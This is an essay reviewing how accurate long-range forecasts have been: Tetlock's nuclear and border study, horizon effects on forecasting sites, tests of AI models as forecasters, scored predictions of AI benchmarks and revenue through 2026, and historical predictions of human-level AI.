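Forecasters counted as specialists if they had worked on the subject professionally. There were 15 specialists for nuclear proliferation across the two years and nine for borders. The others were highly educated generalists. The table gives Brier scores and the score for a rule that always forecasts the actual frequency of change. Nobody could have used that rule at the time, because it requires knowing how many changes would happen.

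| Topic and horizon | Share that changed | Specialists | Generalists | Base-rate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

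Nuclear specialists did better than generalists because they were better at telling likely cases from unlikely ones. Over 25 years, they gave an average chance of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for generalists. When specialists gave a change more than a 50% chance, it failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists, so they weren't simply predicting proliferation everywhere.

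On average, the Brier score worsened by about 0.002 per year of horizon for nuclear questions and 0.005 for border questions. Part of this decline is unrelated to skill, because more borders change in 25 years than in five, and events with a 23% base rate are harder to score well on than events with a 10% base rate. Comparing forecasters with the base-rate rule allows for this. On borders, forecasters' error was about a third lower than the rule's at five years but only about an eighth lower at 25 years. Nuclear specialists tied with the rule at five years, when almost nothing had happened, and had half its error at 25 years.

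Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the spread of nuclear weapons may be easier to forecast than border changes, because scientists understand what it takes to build a nuclear weapon much better than political scientists understand why borders change. A weapons programme also takes years, so knowing which countries had one in 1997 was still useful for forecasting 2006, when North Korea held its first nuclear test.

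The researchers deliberately made the test favourable by looking for conditions that change slowly, have known causes and have a base rate of between 5% and 25% over 25 years. A forecaster can do fairly well in such cases by expecting little change. That would be a poor strategy for AI, which has recently changed a great deal from one year to the next. However, the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. More careful work might have produced better forecasts.

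The nuclear result also depends on only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, and Pakistan's tests followed India's in the same year. On a related question in 1997, the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the other forecasters gave 13%. The specialists scored better because nobody did, but they would have scored worse if it had happened even once.

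Knowing who was more accurate doesn't always help with the longest forecasts. The specialists and the others gave almost the same chance of nuclear use within 100 years, 40% and 42%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analysed a 2022 tournament and found almost no correlation between forecasters' near-term accuracy and their views on long-run risks.

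### The trap in comparing horizons

Forecasting websites have far more data, but most of their forecasts are for no more than a few years ahead. Grilo (2023), in *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions*, found only eight Metaculus questions where forecasts made five years before the question was settled could be scored.

In a 2021 analysis for Rethink Priorities, Charles Dillon examined 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record predictions. The average Brier score was 0.162 for forecasts less than a year ahead, 0.149 for three to five years and 0.140 for more than five years. Lower scores are better, so taken at face value, the longer-range forecasts were more accurate. On Metaculus, accuracy was slightly worse at longer range, with scores rising from 0.151 for less than a year to 0.169 for the longest horizons.

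The PredictionBook result probably arises because people ask different questions about different periods. Suppose a website has easy questions, such as whether a stable country will still exist, and hard ones, such as who will win a close election. Forecasters do worse on both kinds when they look further ahead:

| Questions | One year ahead | Five years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.05 | 0.10 |
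| Hard | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| All | 0.185 | 0.115 |

The bottom row assumes that 90% of the one-year forecasts are on hard questions and 90% of the five-year forecasts are on easy ones. The five-year forecasts then look much better overall, even though they are worse on each kind of question (an effect called Simpson's paradox).

The solution is to compare forecasts made at different times on the same question. The blogger niplav did this in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* and found that later forecasts were generally more accurate on both websites. niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than chance, and got answers from less than a day to about 10²¹ years, depending on the method. Tetlock and colleagues similarly projected that forecasts about borders would become no better than saying 50% after just over 50 years. That figure also deserves little confidence,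 because it comes from curves fitted to only three time horizons.

Forecasts can also look too low when they are scored before their deadline. Suppose that in 2020 forecasters gave each of 100 events a 30% chance of happening by 2030, and that they were perfectly calibrated. By 2026 perhaps 20 of the events have happened, and the other 80 questions are still open. If only the settled questions are scored, events given a 30% chance will appear to happen every time. The forecasts will look much too low until the other questions close in 2030. Early scores for forecasts of AI milestones can have the same problem.

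Recent tests of AI forecasters also include many questions that haven't been resolved yet. ForecastBench's questions cover periods from a week to ten years, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that most of those resolved so far had the shortest horizons.

On both websites, Rethink Priorities found that events happened less often than people forecast, and that the gap grew with the horizon. People may be reluctant to give a very low probability to something that sounds plausible and has years to happen. A correction fitted to half of the PredictionBook data would lower an 80% forecast to about 74% for an event less than a year away, and to about 58% for one more than five years away. But when Dillon tested the correction on the other half, the corrected long-range forecasts were still not well calibrated, so we can't apply the same correction to other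 subjects.

### Testing long forecasts sooner

Forecasters can learn something about a long forecast before it comes due by agreeing on milestones. If two people disagree about whether human-level AI will arrive by 2040, they could look for something that one expects by 2028 and the other does not. It is hard to find milestones that are informative about the final outcome, since a forecaster can be right about the milestone and wrong about what follows.

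Another test is whether someone's short and long forecasts fit together. If an event has the same chance f of happening in each period, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

If an event is equally likely to happen in any given year, a 10% chance in five years implies a 19% chance in ten years and a 41% chance in 25. Tetlock and colleagues found that people who gave at least 10% for the first five years usually raised their later forecasts by less than this formula implies. Nuclear specialists came closest to it. Comparing forecasts with the formula is less useful for AI timelines, because the chance of human-level AI arriving in a given year may rise as the technology improves.

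Tetlock and colleagues also recommend that believers in long-range forecasting and skeptics design studies together. Each side would choose difficult questions for the other and state in advance how much a given result would change its mind. The results would then be harder to explain away, though they would not arrive any sooner.

Simulations remove most of the wait to find out whether a long forecast was right. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) ran simulated worlds from two strategy games and an epidemic model to a certain point, gave AI models a written report on each world's condition, and asked what would happen next. They then replayed each world from that point, usually 1,000 times, with different random events. If a city suffered an earthquake in 30 of 1,000 replays, the right forecast was 3%. A real-world forecast of 3% can never be checked this way, because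 history happens only once. But a game's rules stay fixed, while new laws, inventions and wars can change how the real world works.

### How well do AI forecasters see further ahead?

AI systems now match top human forecasters on short-range questions, and Alexander argues that researchers need to find out how their accuracy declines on other kinds of questions. Lee and colleagues tested 24 models on a city-building game and found that their error in predicting quantities was almost 80% higher ten game years ahead than three. Error on yes-or-no questions did not rise, because the mix of questions changed with the horizon, as it did on PredictionBook.

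In forecasts of a game of competing civilisations, the models' error more than doubled as the horizon went from 30 to 150 turns. None of the models beat a simple rule that assumed the same changes as in other games, though they had not seen those games. Their growth forecasts were also too low. At the longest horizon, 56% of outcomes were above the models' 75th percentile, when only 25% should have been.

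Models can also make the opposite mistake and extend a trend too far. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave models the early weeks of 1,339 American measles seasons from 1928 to 1962. More capable models were more accurate two weeks ahead but less accurate 16 to 20 weeks ahead. The more capable models detected the rapid growth in cases but projected it too far ahead, while most outbreaks peaked and declined. In simulated data, the same reversal appeared when exponential growth came to a stop, but not when growth was linear. One model, forecasting prices in Brazil in the 1980s, listed a currency reform as a possible end to the hyperinflation, but its central forecasts were still about seven million times too high.

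This reversal may not be general. Merrill and colleagues also found it in the civilisation game, but Lee and colleagues used the same game with different questions and found that more capable models tended to be more accurate at every horizon. Both teams mostly limited how much the models could reason before answering, so specialised forecasting systems might do better. System design does matter in finance. In *Long-Horizon Forecasting of Complete Financial Statements with Forma* (2026), the accuracy score of the best general-purpose language model fell from 32.5% one step ahead to 7.8% at 20 steps, while a specialised model's fell from 38.0% to 23.7%.

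Results on conditional questions were mixed. In the civilisation game, Lee and colleagues told the models one true fact about the future and let them revise their forecasts. When the fact made a real difference, the models usually revised in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. On average, the revised forecasts were no more accurate than the originals. The models did better in the epidemic, where they predicted infections after a vaccination campaign. All 23 models in the comparison beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. A vaccine's effect on an epidemic follows a well-understood process, which may be why it was easier to predict than the consequences of an event in a strategy game.

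The epidemic questions were also about cause and effect, which ordinary conditional questions often are not. Alexander's example is whether the economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election. The answer could be yes simply because a weak economy helps them win. In a simulation, researchers can change one thing, replay the same world and measure the difference. The Forecasting Research Institute is preparing a new test of AI systems on conditional questions about the real world, with results expected in early 2027.

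## How well have people forecast AI progress so far?

The record of scored AI forecasts goes back to 2016 and mostly covers forecasts for a few years ahead or less. Forecasters have usually underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing AI systems. Recently they have also underestimated AI revenue, though most correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

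*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) overstates the record when it describes AI's abilities as a consistent surprise to experts for over a decade. Forecasts in one early survey and one large tournament showed no overall tendency to overestimate or underestimate progress, and a group who followed AI closely predicted most of their chosen test scores for 2025 fairly well.

### Milestones in surveys of AI researchers

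In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI scientists when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a school history essay. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their median dates with events up to 2023. Six milestones had come early and six were late, including several that had still not happened. Only one milestone, beating the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the scientists' ranges, because AI had still not reached it.

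Grace asked the same questions in 2022, mostly of different people, and the forecasts were much worse. By 2023 nine milestones had arrived, all before the median dates. The researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of arriving that early. Some had already happened when the survey went out. For example, an AI called Pluribus had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the researchers forecast that for 2027. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey and reached five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

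The earliest median date in the 2022 forecasts was 2024, so a review in 2023 could find milestones that had arrived early but none that were late. The count of nine early and none late is therefore weaker evidence that the forecasts were too slow, but this doesn't explain why the misses were so large. The researchers were also poor at predicting which tasks AI would master first. The correlation between the tasks they expected it to master soonest and the ones it did master was only 0.1 to 0.2.

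Alexander suspects that many researchers choose a number of years that sounds reasonable rather than a specific date. Between the two surveys, which were six years apart, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later. It would not have moved if researchers had a fixed date in mind, and it would have moved six years if they always gave the same number of years. Someone who always says "about seven years" would be right in 2016 about a milestone that arrives in 2023, but six years too late when asked again in 2022. So the good results from 2016 may be partly luck.

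The grading is also debatable. Alexander counts two milestones as achieved when scoring the 2016 survey but not when scoring the 2022 one: transcribing accented speech as well as a human and building a 3D model of a scene from a video. The 2016 researchers would have had four early milestones instead of six if neither counted, and the 2022 researchers would have had 11 instead of nine if both did.

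### Test scores from 2021 to 2023

Forecasts of benchmark scores are less open to dispute, because benchmarks produce a number. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on several benchmarks. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the record on 30 June of each of the next four years. The two most notable benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition maths problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level.

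The forecasters predicted that the record on MATH would be 12.7% in June 2022. It was 50.3%, after a single system, Google's Minerva, raised it from about 7%. On both benchmarks, the results were far into the upper tail of the forecasts. The software may be part of the reason the forecasts were too narrow. One participant recalled that an early version of Hypermind's tool limited how wide a forecast could be.

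Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, scored the next round of forecasts, including his own from July 2022. The MATH record for June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU record was at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters were badly wrong about MMLU again. Steinhardt had warned at the time that their median of 72.5% looked too low, because combining two existing systems should give about 74.2%.

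Steinhardt thought experts did worse than other forecasters in the first round and better in the second. But his impression of experts in the first round came from hallway conversations, while experts in the second wrote down probabilities and could win small prizes for accuracy. So experts' casual remarks may be a poor guide to what they would forecast with more care.

Even forecasts of test scores can lead to disputes about which results count. Soon after the June 2023 deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code reached 84.3% on MATH. Steinhardt's rules excluded calculators, since a program can solve some contest problems by trying every possible answer. But a reader pointed out that the matching Metaculus question didn't seem to exclude them.

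Metaculus also ran a much broader tournament, which Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. To test for bias, Prieto looked at where each outcome fell in the crowd's forecast distribution. Across all the questions together, the outcomes were spread evenly from the lowest percentiles to the highest, as they should be if forecasts are unbiased and calibrated.

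This balance arose because the crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. It also overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but by little enough that chance could explain it. The benchmark questions are probably the most relevant to AI's abilities. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that scientists mostly use for simulations, and the number of papers over six months can depend on when conferences set their deadlines.

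The Metaculus crowd was not very accurate in either direction. About 70% of its forecasts beat one that spread the probability evenly over the possible answers, but its average score was much lower than on Metaculus's other numerical questions. Its ranges were also too narrow. When progress fell short of the crowd's median forecast, it fell below the 10th percentile more than half the time. With well-calibrated forecasts, that would happen in only a fifth of such cases. Forecasts made about two years ahead did no worse than those made less than a year ahead, so a longer horizon doesn't explain the poor scores.

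### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to predict dangers to humanity and try to persuade each other. They answered 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the outcomes of the 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. The table shows the chance each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

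| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' first answers were even lower. Before they accounted for Minerva, they gave a 5% chance that the MATH record would exceed 55% by June 2024. According to Steinhardt, the record had passed 55% a year before that date.

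The olympiad result needs some care, because forecasts scored before their deadline tend to look too low. If AI had not won gold in 2025, the question would have stayed open and the sample would have had one fewer surprise. The three benchmark forecasts were for fixed dates, so they don't have this problem.

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters. That made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology, and the two groups were almost equally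 accurate over all the questions.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, perhaps slightly better than "no change" but not better than extending the trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. On the AI benchmarks, "no change" would have been wrong in the same direction as the forecasters, and by more.

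As mentioned earlier, participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks. More of the questions come due in 2030.

### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict developments in AI during 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed forecasts from 421 of them. Most had only a few years' experience in AI, if any, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their forecasts of AI test scores were good. On each question, between 111 and 149 people also chose to give a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer.

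| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| RE-Bench (AI engineering, expert level = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
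| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

(Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publication, so the coverage figure for that row may be slightly out.)

On average, 77% of outcomes fell within the forecasters' ranges, close to the 80% they intended. Economists' ranges were also wide enough for forecasts less than a year ahead, but were too narrow for longer ones.

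The almost perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. OpenAI announced a model called o3 while people were still answering, and the record score jumped from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were much too low and those made afterwards were somewhat too high, so the errors largely cancelled out.

The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The figure is for yearly revenue at December's rate, and some forecasters may have misread it as the total for the year. The survey also gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But neither mistake explains most of the error. Revenue grew almost fivefold, while many forecasters expected it to double or triple. Even tripling from the correct starting figure would give only $19.2 billion.

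Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third in the survey. In a review for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports overestimating scores on nearly every benchmark and greatly underestimating revenue. Cotra points out that people are usually thought to make the opposite errors, underestimating test scores and overestimating AI's practical value.

Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 were no better or worse at predicting benchmark scores than those who expected it later. People who agree about next year's scores can still disagree about what those scores mean. The survey, like the 2022 tournament, was therefore little help in deciding whose long-range views to believe.

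Another group of readers gave ranges that were clearly too narrow. In late 2024 the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini asked visitors to his website to answer 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030 with ranges they were 90% sure of. One question was how the best AI would rank in a programming contest, and readers who had no idea could have answered "between 0% and 100%". More than a year before learning the result, Carlini (2025) noticed that the readers' ranges overlapped so little that no possible answer could fall inside more than half of them.

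Carlini found the same overconfidence on the other questions, both among people who expected very rapid progress and among those who expected almost none. He asked his readers to forecast two to five years ahead instead of one, which may be why their ranges were worse than those in the AI Digest survey.

### The expert panel and the events of 2026

The largest continuing exercise is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which began in the summer of 2025. Its 339 experts from industry, universities and elsewhere answer new questions every month, as do superforecasters and members of the public. Many of the forecasts are for the end of 2026 or later, but AI has already surpassed several of them.

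In a survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of competitive programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the record was 53% by the end of 2025.

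Todd, a panel member who writes about AI, compared several of the panel's forecasts with what happened. Todd had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most panellists expected. The record was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. Most of the panel had therefore expected a lower score by the end of 2026 than AI Digest's readers had correctly predicted for the end of 2025.

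The panel also predicted the task time horizon used by the AI evaluator METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a set success rate. Most panellists expected AI to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which looked about right in October.

Todd attributes the low forecasts to two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 nobody could be sure the faster trend would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, which made those forecasts too low. Todd also underestimated how quickly a low score can rise when it grows exponentially. If a score doubles every six months, it takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. If a forecaster sees a rise of two points and expects another two, their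 forecasts will soon be far too low.

Almost everyone underestimated progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an important unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

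The older surveys included a similar milestone, proving new theorems as difficult as those in top mathematics journals. The researchers' median forecast for it was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey.

In January 2026, Cotra made ten predictions about specific tasks AI might do, giving five about an 80% chance of happening by December and five about 20%. She reviewed them that August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). By then, AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved every problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It had arguably also produced a passable story game and mathematics worthy of a top journal, though people doubted that it could write the paper well enough. Nobody seemed to have used it to plan a wedding from start to finish.

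Cotra estimates that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities look more accurate than that estimate suggests, since they implied about five successes by December, and by mid-August there had been two clear successes and two arguable ones.

### AI 2027 and the company leaders

Some forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it has. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might progress to superintelligence. Its authors grade it by comparing the pace of real progress with the scenario's. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that real progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, the 16 months from publication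 to August would have brought about 12 months of the scenario's progress.

These figures are rough, and the forecasters graded their own predictions. The 65% is an average across several categories of prediction. The individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 are about computing power. The August review also dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of these was a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best result at the time was 74.5%. Removing predictions that progress fell short of would make progress look faster, so some of the rise since February may come from the change in which predictions were counted.

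*AI 2027* was still closer to events than most forecasts. It correctly predicted that AI agents would struggle to win ordinary users while becoming useful to programmers. It wrongly predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026. Its revenue figures were also too low. It gave the largest AI company annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, but Todd puts Anthropic's figure at about $65 billion.

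The scenario also shows the course of events its authors thought most likely, which for several of them was faster than their median forecast. Progress at three-quarters of the scenario's pace is therefore weaker evidence of bias than it would be if the scenario were a median forecast.

Leaders of AI companies have also expected advances sooner than they came, though not by much in Todd's view. When they said something would happen in six months, someone who allowed six to 18 months would have done well.

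AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, reports worse results. Of the first five forecasts to be settled, only the prediction that AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad in 2025 came true. The misses include claims that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 (Dario Amodei of Anthropic), that AI agents would join the workforce that year (Sam Altman of OpenAI) and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Elon Musk of xAI).

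Five forecasts is a small sample, and the site deliberately picks the most attention-grabbing ones. Counting hits and misses also treats a forecast that is a few months early the same as one that is decades early. Both verdicts can be right if leaders often miss their deadlines by only a little.

### Tests, money and the wider economy

In the table, "too low" means that forecasters expected less than happened.

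| Forecasters | Made in | Horizon | Benchmarks and abilities | Business, use and other measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2016 | Up to 7 years | No lean by 2023 | – |
| Metaculus tournament | From 2019 | Mostly up to 2 years | Too low | Computing and papers too high, economic indicators about right |
| Hypermind | 2021 | 10 months | Far too low | – |
| AI researchers | 2022 | Up to 1 year | Far too low | – |
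| Persuasion tournament | 2022 | 2–3 years | Too low | – |
| AI Digest readers | 2024–25 | 1 year | Mostly close | Revenue too low, public concern too high |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | Up to 17 months | Somewhat too high | Revenue too low, company value too high |
| Expert panel | 2025 | Up to 16 months | Far too low | Revenue and use at work too low |
| Company leaders | Various | Often months | Somewhat too high | – |

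AI revenue has recently grown faster than superforecasters expected, whereas until about 2023 people could reasonably say that AI improved quickly on tests while its practical effects disappointed. Superforecasters on the expert panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July. Higher forecasts could still be wrong, and Todd thinks his own median of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high.

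AI use at work was only slightly ahead of expectations. Most panellists thought people would use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on output or employment in the economy as a whole by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

AI revenue can grow fivefold without showing up in national statistics, because it starts from a small base. Forecasts of "no large effect" would have been right about almost any new technology at this stage, so their accuracy is weak evidence that forecasters understand how AI will affect the economy.

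There are also far fewer scored forecasts of AI adoption and economic effects than of benchmark results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because nobody can measure calibration properly without them.

### Did people choose questions where progress was fast?

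Benchmarks consist of tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can usually check, so they are not a random sample of what people do at work. Companies can also train AI on similar tasks and measure the improvement. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years of release because AI systems get close to the top score. Cotra says she picked her ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier than most for AI.

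Other questions would have given a more mixed record. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to fold laundry as well as a person by about 2021, but in 2023 it still couldn't. No popular benchmark tests anything like planning a wedding, which takes months of messages, changes of plan and judgements about what the couple would like.

Forecasters sometimes pick a task because AI is bad at it. In 2023, Jessica Taylor chose a word puzzle that asks for a list of 20 words with particular repetitions, and she expected AI to still fail at something similar in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* records that forecast as wrong.

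The choice of questions can't fully explain the errors, however. Forecasters knew which benchmark they were predicting and could have allowed for AI improving quickly on that kind of test, but their forecasts were still too low. The choice does limit how far the result applies, because people who underestimated AI progress in competition maths may not have underestimated its progress in doing laundry.

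Scoring forecasts early also exaggerates the number of underestimates, as with the olympiad question. When Todd wrote in October, a benchmark record could already have passed a forecast for the end of 2026, but a forecast that hadn't been reached could still be met by the end of the year. This matters little for FrontierMath, where the record was almost three times Todd's forecast with three months to go, but it matters more where the forecast was close, as with revenue. The AI Digest results don't have this problem, because Epoch AI scored them after the year had ended, and the benchmark forecasts showed no clear tendency to be too high or too low.

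### Many errors or one?

A system that is better at maths is usually better at programming and exams too, so forecasters who underestimate such a system will be wrong on several benchmarks at once. In Steinhardt's second round, GPT-4 set the record on MMLU, and a version of GPT-4 with extra training set the record on MATH. Epoch AI finds that scores on the five AI Digest benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect the same general ability.

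The forecasts in the 2022 tournament look much worse if its four AI results were independent than if they all depended on the general speed of progress. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities implied a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' implied about 1 in 500. But suppose any speed of progress high enough to produce the least likely result, the olympiad gold, would also have produced the other three. The chance of all four would then be the chance of the gold alone, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts, so the experts' four misses would amount to one moderately unlucky forecast.

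The second figure is probably closer to the truth than the first. Dozens of forecasts that were too low in the same year for systems built with the same methods should count as only one or two surprises. Low forecasts in different years are better evidence, because forecasters could have learned from the earlier ones. Hypermind's forecasts were too low for 2022, the tournament's were too low for 2024, and most of the panel's were too low for 2026, while AI Digest's were about right for 2025. The superforecasters in the tournament had even seen Minerva's results before giving their final answers.

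Three large misses in the same direction suggest a bias towards expecting too little progress, but three is a small number, and different people made the forecasts. The evidence of overprecision, or giving ranges that are too narrow, is stronger. Results should rarely fall far out in the tail of a calibrated forecast, but they did for Hypermind's forecasters on both main benchmarks in the first year and on MMLU again in the second.

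## What do past predictions of human-level AI show?

Researchers have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and every predicted date that has passed was too early. Forecasters with no bias would have left the same kind of record, because a prediction that is too late can't be proven wrong until human-level AI arrives. The missed dates therefore don't show that AI forecasters always expect it too soon.

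### The founders' predictions

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years for a computer to beat the reigning champion in a match. In 1960 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that intelligent machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in about 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any human in about 1994, give or take ten years.

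For Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many such predictions to their original sources to test the view that people have repeatedly overhyped AI. Some were less bold when read in context. Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, so Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. But people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them, so this addition softens the prediction less than it may seem.

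The most extreme prediction may have been made up. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, but Minsky said the journalist had invented the quote. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could explore the moon for months. By 1977 John McCarthy, another founder of the field, was giving a range of five to 500 years.

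Muehlhauser concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility after that. AI boomed again in the early 1980s, but mostly because companies were buying expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow problem. One, which configured computer orders, was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984, when they warned colleagues against repeating the earlier overconfidence. The failed predictions therefore came mostly from one period and a small group, the field's founders, so they are much weaker evidence than a string of separate failures would be.

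Some people in the 1960s doubted that the methods of the time would lead to human-level AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised those methods in 1965, and Muehlhauser found his criticisms largely correct, though he had 50 years of hindsight. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which groups of components work together instead of each performing one easily described step. These were objections to particular methods, so they don't automatically apply to the very different systems of 2026.

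### Always 20 years away?

A common joke is that human-level AI is always 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, tested this on 95 dated predictions made since 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if someone had given a range. In 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%), human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away. Predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

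People may predict that human-level AI is about 20 years away because that is soon enough to make their work seem important but late enough that a wrong prediction won't embarrass them during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict human-level AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. The data did not support this idea, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the person's expected death.

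The evidence for the joke is fairly weak, since about two-thirds of the experts gave dates outside the 16-to-25-year range. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) adds that errors in the analysis make it doubtful that experts and non-experts gave similar dates. Even if they did, non-experts may have been repeating what experts told them.

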